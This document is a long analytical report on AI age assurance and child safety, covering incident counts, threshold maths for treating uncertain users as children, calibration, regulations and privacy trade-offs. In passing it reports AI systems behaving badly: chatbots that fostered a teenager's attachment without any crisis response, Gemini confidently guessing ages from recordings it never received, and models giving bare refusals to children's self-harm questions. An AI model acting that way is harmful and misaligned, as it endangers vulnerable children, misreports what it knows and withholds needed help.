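Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have, and classified each by the failure most directly involved.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

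The deployment and governance category includes 398 cases in which a system broke the norms of its setting, 227 in which a company broke rules, and 146 in which the design encouraged people to rely on the system too much or treat it as human. The model behaviour category covers errors such as invented facts and unreliable output.

The researchers had no category for missing social understanding, so these categories don't show how often it was to blame. They placed My AI's conversations with 13-year-olds among the broken norms, although one could also call them a failure to respond suitably to a child. Even if a lack of social understanding caused every broken norm and every model error, it would account for only 594 incidents, or 45%.

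Adding the 146 cases of over-reliance would raise the share to 56%, but in those cases the child had usually misunderstood the machine. One case involved a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. The failures Jiao and colleagues list include a design that invited emotional attachment and the lack of any crisis procedure. A chatbot that understood the boy better might have detected that he was in danger, but it could have helped only if its designers had also given it a way to respond.

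Many other incidents could have been prevented without social understanding. In 2023 pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls at their school. An app that refused to undress anyone in a photograph would have prevented the harm without judging anybody's age. Checking users' behaviour for signs of distress would not have protected the girls, because they never used the app. Sexual depictions of children and their distribution account for 447 incidents, a third of the total.

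The numbers are provisional. Two researchers coded the incidents independently and agreed only moderately on the type of failure (0.67, where 1 is perfect). They disagreed most about whether a case was a broken norm or a broken rule, and whether misuse was careless or malicious. These disagreements fall within a single row of the table, so they should affect the totals less than the detailed counts. The researchers recorded only one main failure per incident and do not claim that it caused the harm.

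A more serious problem is that news reports and court cases tend to involve sudden, shocking events. A chatbot that gradually makes a lonely child more dependent on it, or keeps giving a child answers they can't follow, may never cause a reported incident. A chatbot's lack of social understanding could matter more in these cases than in the recorded ones. The records are therefore evidence against it being the main cause of the harm reported so far, but they provide little evidence about unreported harm.

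### Adults treated as teenagers

Mistaking an adult for a teenager also causes problems. TechRadar suggested early in 2026 that night-time use or questions about teenage subjects might be enough to move even a long-standing adult subscriber to ChatGPT's version for teenagers. Adults who are moved lose romantic and sexual role play and some discussion of mature subjects. Teenagers can't switch off the filter for sensitive content, so these adults presumably can't either until OpenAI corrects their age. The rules for under-18s also forbid first-person violent role play, even if it isn't graphic, which could frustrate an adult who uses ChatGPT to write fiction.

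An adult who appeals has to give the age-checking company Persona a selfie, an identity document or both. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who says they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if asked for a selfie, and reports that some users see the appeals as a step towards identity checks for everyone.

Mistaking adults for minors probably burdens young adults most. A 19-year-old student may write much like a 17-year-old and keep similar hours. A selfie may not settle the student's age either, which would leave an identity document as the only way to prove it.

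Even a low error rate would affect many people. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to Common Sense Media, and Engadget's earlier report on the abandoned adult mode put the number of teenagers at about 100 million. If the system misclassified 1% of the remaining 900 million as children, 9 million adults would be in the wrong version, compared with 12 million teenagers misclassified as adults at the leaked 12% error rate. The harm to each adult is usually smaller and easier to reverse, since OpenAI tells them about the change and lets them appeal. A child in the adult version isn't notified and may not want to correct the mistake.

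## How should a system act when it cannot tell who it is dealing with?

A system that cannot tell whether someone is a child should treat them as one if wrongly treating them as an adult would do more harm, on average, than the opposite mistake. A child often has more to lose, so even a few per cent chance that the person is a child can justify this. Most laws set no limit on how often an age check may be wrong, but New York has set limits that take effect in January 2027.

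### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the person is a child, *M* the cost of treating a child as an adult, and *F* the cost of treating an adult as a child. Treating the person as an adult costs *p* × *M* on average, and treating them as a child costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Protection is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If *M* is 20 times *F*, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 6% chance of being a child. Treating them all as adults would expose about 60 children, for a total harm of 1,200 times *F* (60 × 20). Treating them all as children would restrict about 940 adults, for a total harm of 940 times *F*, so it would be better. If the chance were 4%, the totals would be 800 and 960 times *F*, and it would be better to treat them all as adults.

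On a service where 5% of users are children, a new user has a 5% chance of being a child before the system knows anything about them. Because this is above the 4.8% threshold, the system should start everyone in the children's version and move people out as evidence accumulates that they are adults.

*M* and *F* are partly value judgements, and a company has reasons to misjudge them. Restricted adults complain and cancel their subscriptions, but a child in the adult version may never complain. Fines can correct this by making the company pay for the harm to children. *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

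### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 3 in 100 of the people to whom the system gives a 3% chance of being a child really are children. If 10 in 100 are, the system will treat all 100 as adults, for a total loss of 200*F*, when protecting them all would have caused a loss of 90*F*. If it gives a 10% chance to 100 people of whom only 2 are children, it will restrict 98 adults, for a total loss of 98*F*, when treating all 100 as adults would have caused a loss of 40*F*.

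A system that is well calibrated in testing can be badly calibrated in use if the test had a different share of children. Half of the speakers in Zhang and colleagues' test conversations were children. If a system calibrated on such a test is used on a service where 5% of users are children, a user it gives a 50% chance of being a child has a true chance of only 5%, and a user it gives a 90% chance has a true chance of 32%. A developer can convert the figures by multiplying the odds (the chance of a child divided by the chance of an adult) by 5/95. This assumes that children and adults on the service write like those in the test.

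Calibration is also hard to check near such a low threshold. If about 5% of a group are children, a developer needs the true ages of about 1,800 people in it to estimate that share to within one percentage point.

### When the costs depend on the request

One threshold can't suit every request to a chatbot. The ratios in this table are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

| Request | M ÷ F | Treat as a child above |
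|---|---|---|
| How to recognise an overdose | 0.5 | 67% |
| How to add fractions | 1 | 50% |
| How to get a ball off a roof | 20 | 4.8% |
| How many sleeping pills to take | 200 | 0.5% |

A user with a 2% chance of being a child should get the adult answer to the first three questions and the child's answer to the fourth. The ratio for overdoses is below 1 because a simplified or evasive answer could lead to the death of an adult's friend. A setting that switches the whole account to a children's version applies one choice to every question despite these differences.

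### What each cautious response costs

A system that is unsure can do more than choose between two labels.

| Response | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone as a child | Adults lose content and detail | When a child-friendly answer omits something urgent |
| Protect only risky requests | A few adults lose some answers | When a harmful request sounds innocent |
| Ask the user's age | A few seconds | When a child lies |
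| Check documents | Time, privacy | When people have no documents or borrow them |
| Slow down or stop | Delay | When stopping creates a danger |
| Refer to a person | Wages and waiting | When the person gets too little information |

Applying protections only to risky requests fits the table of thresholds best, but it works only if the system recognises the risk. The language models that recommended adult-rated films to teenagers mostly became cautious only when the request contained an alarming word.

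The decision rule also shows when a check is worthwhile. Suppose a check is always right and places a burden *C* on the user. It is worthwhile if *C* is less than both *p* × *M* and (1 − *p*) × *F*. If *M* is again 20 times *F* and *C* is a quarter of *F*, the system should check everyone whose chance of being a child is between 1.25% and 75%. It should treat people below that range as adults and people above it as children, without a check. Real checks are sometimes wrong, which narrows the range.

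Asking the user's age is the easiest check, and it may be enough when someone wants help with a ladder. It won't stop a 15-year-old who lies to get adult material. With a young child, it is sometimes better to ask whether a grown-up is nearby, since the answer affects what is safe whatever the child's exact age.

A car can be cautious without guessing anyone's age. Driving 100 metres past a school at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about nine seconds longer. If hitting a child is a million times worse than that delay, slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents such a collision more than once in a million trips. However, a car that stops completely on a freeway or in front of an ambulance is itself a hazard.

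### Why a person may not settle the doubt

A person who answers a system's question has only the information the system sends. The remote worker in Austin who wrongly told a Waymo car that it could pass a school bus had received one question covering both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that the signals were off, or that the worker could not see them. It would be safer to ask separately whether a red light is flashing and whether a stop arm is out, to offer "can't tell" as an answer, and to keep the car still until both answers are a clear no.

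However the questions are worded, workers may come to expect harmless answers if almost every question turns out to be a false alarm. People who read Zhang and colleagues' hardest conversations were right only 73% of the time, so forwarding a chat to a reviewer adds little unless the reviewer can also ask the user something or consult colleagues.

The system also has to detect its own uncertainty before it can ask a person for help. Gemini confidently guessed children's ages from recordings it had never received, so it would not have referred any of those guesses to a person on call.

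### What the law requires

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. Those aimed mainly at children must treat every user as a child. A general service has these duties only if it knows that a user is under 13, and an age check showing that a user is 11 counts as knowledge, according to the *COPPA* enforcement statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. A general service can therefore avoid these duties by not checking its users' ages.

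The agency issued the statement in February 2026 to encourage age checks. It will not penalise general services for collecting data for an age check without a parent's consent, provided they use the data for nothing else, delete it promptly and choose a method likely to give "reasonably accurate results". This matters for face and voice checks because the amended COPPA rule counts face templates and voiceprints as personal information, as Mondaq's *Enforcement Begins Soon For Significant COPPA Rule Amendments* explains.

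The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that carry pornography, or that allow material about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep under-18s away from it. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) requires a method to be accurate in the laboratory, keep working in poor light and when children try to cheat, give consistent results from trustworthy evidence, and avoid bias between groups. Ticking a box to say "I am 18" does not count. Services that estimate age must also use a challenge age.

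Ofcom's list of suitable methods leaves out predicting age from how someone uses an account. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) says systems that do this may have missed large numbers of children on some social media services. The law firm TLT's *Determining User Age* (2026) points out that they also can't check age at sign-up, because they need to observe a user for some time first. This second objection is weaker for a service that starts everyone in the children's version.

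The government plans to ban under-16s from some social media from spring 2027. To prepare, it asked Ofcom for the *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). According to TLT, Ofcom accepts photo-ID matching, digital identity services, bank checks and face estimation in the assessment.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalties, according to the Australian Government's *Social media minimum age* page. The government expects platforms to combine several checks and keep monitoring those checks, but Information Age's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians' ages* reports that platforms need not check everyone.

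The guidance draws on a government-sponsored trial of age-checking technology, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry*. The trial's final report concluded in 2025 that age checks could be private, efficient and effective, but that no single method suited every use. The report is stronger evidence that suitable tools exist than that platforms use them well.

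From January 2027, California will bar services from giving a user an "addictive feed", or sending notifications at certain hours, unless they know or have reasonably determined that the user is not a minor, or a parent consents (Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026)). The state's Department of Justice has proposed that companies use methods whose accuracy they can test and express as a rate. In mid-2026 it was still reviewing comments on the draft.

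A second California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code, would make companies either estimate users' ages or protect everyone as they would a child. A court injunction was still blocking it in early 2026, according to Mondaq's *Little Users, Big Rules*. Since January 2026, a third California law has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Like COPPA, it protects only children the company has identified.

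The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education took effect in February 2025. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A classroom robot may detect that a pupil is frowning, but it may not infer from her expression that she is frustrated. The ban does not apply to a chatbot that infers the same thing from her typed words. Outside work and education, anyone who uses emotion recognition must generally tell the people exposed to it.

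### Does any law set an acceptable error rate?

New York's final rules, published on 28 July 2026, apply to the same kind of feeds and notifications as California's law and limit the share of children whom an age check may pass as adults, according to Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*. This contradicts Stewart and colleagues, who write that no regulation sets such a limit.

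The table compares most of these limits with what a face estimator might achieve if its errors followed a bell curve and its average error were 1.45 years, which is the best program's figure for teenagers.

| Child's age | New York's limit | Passed with no buffer | Passed with a challenge age of 19.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 | 1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 14–15 | 2% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 8% | 20% | 5% |
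| 17 | 15% | 39% | 14% |

New York's limit for children of 7 and under is 0.1%. Real errors don't follow a bell curve exactly, so a company would probably need a larger buffer than this. Even so, New York's limits are loose enough to spare many young adults the further check they would face under a challenge age of 25.

The limit for 17-year-olds is 150 times the limit for the youngest children. The difference makes sense under the decision rule, because most material that would harm a six-year-old does much less harm to someone who is almost 18. It also reflects what the technology can do.

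The limits don't count users who refuse the check or inconclusive results. A method could therefore meet them by returning "inconclusive" for every difficult face, and the children's safety would depend on what the platform did next. Treating missing answers as "adult" can nearly double an error rate, as it did in GPT-4o's voice results. The annual certification also covers inconclusive results and adults mistaken for children, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. A company therefore can't hide such a method's weakness from the certifier.

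The other laws in force set no accuracy figure. Information Age reports that Australia has "no legally enforceable standard for accuracy". Ofcom tells companies which errors to measure but not how many are too many, and COPPA's "reasonably accurate" is vaguer still. The EU's ban on inferring emotions, which covers classrooms, applies however accurate the system is.

### Privacy

A service may have to check adults' ages to identify children. Ofcom expects that many adults will have to prove their age to keep their accounts under the UK social media ban, according to Cybernews' *UK social media ban could mean more users must prove their age*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch calls the plan "a national ID system by the back door".

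Some age checks need much less information than others. EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, wants companies to check age only when a user tries to open a restricted feature. It recommends zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way for people to prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or birthday. In later comments, EPIC (2026) supported California's draft rules, saying they protect both privacy and speech. New York requires companies to delete or de-identify age-check data immediately after use, according to Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline for Kids Act*.

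These measures answer much of the objection if companies follow them. Stewart and colleagues tried to protect children's recordings but found that a hosting platform had kept copies without telling them. Protecting privacy also makes age checks less accurate. EPIC would put privacy first, but a less accurate check leaves more people near the threshold, where the system must either restrict more adults or let more children through.

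### Adults' access to information

Age checks can keep adults from material they have a right to see, because the software misjudges them or because they would rather leave than show a passport. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, objects that face software mistook more than 40% of 17-year-olds for adults in NIST's tests, and that its errors differ between ethnic groups. A challenge age greatly reduces the number of 17-year-olds who pass as adults, but it adds to the burden on young adults and doesn't remove the differences between ethnic groups.

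In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. According to Mondaq's account of the ruling, adults keep their right to see the material but have no right to avoid the check, and the burden on them is incidental. That reasoning is persuasive for pornography sites, but less so for a chatbot that answers questions about medicine, law and history, because wrongly restricting an adult there could cut them off from far more material.

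Offering several ways to check age helps. Ofcom advises this, and New York requires at least one method that doesn't need a government document. KGI (2025), a policy institute at Georgetown University, argued that New York's draft should do more to balance accuracy against availability because some methods have high error rates. Document checks also exclude some people. According to Biometric Update's *Ofcom identifies 4 age assurance methods as highly-effective for 16 year-olds*, about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 in the UK have neither a passport nor a driving licence, although some could get a free proof-of-age card.

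### Children's own rights

Children have rights to information and privacy under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which also requires adults to give weight to a child's views according to age and maturity. A single cutoff at 18 treats a 17-year-old like a six-year-old. It can also harm the people it is meant to protect, for example, when a teenager who is being abused at home asks a chatbot for help and gets only a refusal.

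The decision rule can take account of this. So far it has assumed that protecting a real child costs nothing. If the protection costs the child *G*, for example in lost information, the threshold becomes

p > F ÷ (F + M − G)

If *M* is 20 times *F* and *G* is 10 times *F*, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. If *G* is as large as *M*, the restriction does not help a child, and the system should not apply it however likely the user is to be a child. This may be true of many of the bare refusals that language models gave to children's questions about self-harm.

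When a system cannot tell whether a user is a child, the best response is to restrict features and leave information available. New York limits personalised feeds and night-time notifications. It also forbids platforms from blocking minors' general access or search just because a parent has not consented. A ban on accounts, as in Australia, takes more away from children and needs stronger evidence of benefit.

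### What to measure before deployment

A developer should first measure how often its system takes children for adults, and adults for children, at the threshold it intends to use. It should measure both errors separately for each year of age near the legal limit, and then by sex, ethnic background, language and disability, because an average can hide a serious failure in one group. If a check passes 1% of the children in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the test and 21% of those in the remaining tenth, its overall error rate is only 3%.

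To be 95% confident that a check wrongly passes fewer than 0.1% of children aged 7 and under, a developer would have to test it on about 3,000 of them without a single error. Few companies could collect that many children's faces or voices without raising the privacy problem again, so it is better for an independent tester to hold the data securely, as NIST does, than for each company to collect its own.

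The next figures to measure are how well calibrated the system is for the service's own users, the share of checks that end without an answer, and the share of children who get through if they keep trying. The people on call need testing too. A developer can mix cases with known answers into the real ones they receive and count how often they wrongly tell the system to go ahead. For a car, the equivalent figures are its miss rates for children and for adults who appear equally tall in the image, its speed past places where a child could be hidden, and its violations per stopped school bus.

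Testing has to cover the whole system in use. Stewart and colleagues recommend recording the software version and date of every test, since a supplier can replace a model without notice. Ofcom asks companies to watch for drift, in which a service's users gradually diverge from the people in the training data. Tests should extend to what the user experiences, because ChatGPT could acknowledge that a user was 13 and still leave the account in the adult version.

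A good age check also does nothing for children who are never asked to take it. Biometric Update reports early evidence from Australia's eSafety Commissioner that platforms had not asked most of the children who still held accounts to prove their age. If a platform gives a check to only 40% of the children who use it, and the check stops 98% of those who take it, the check stops about 39% of all the children on the platform.
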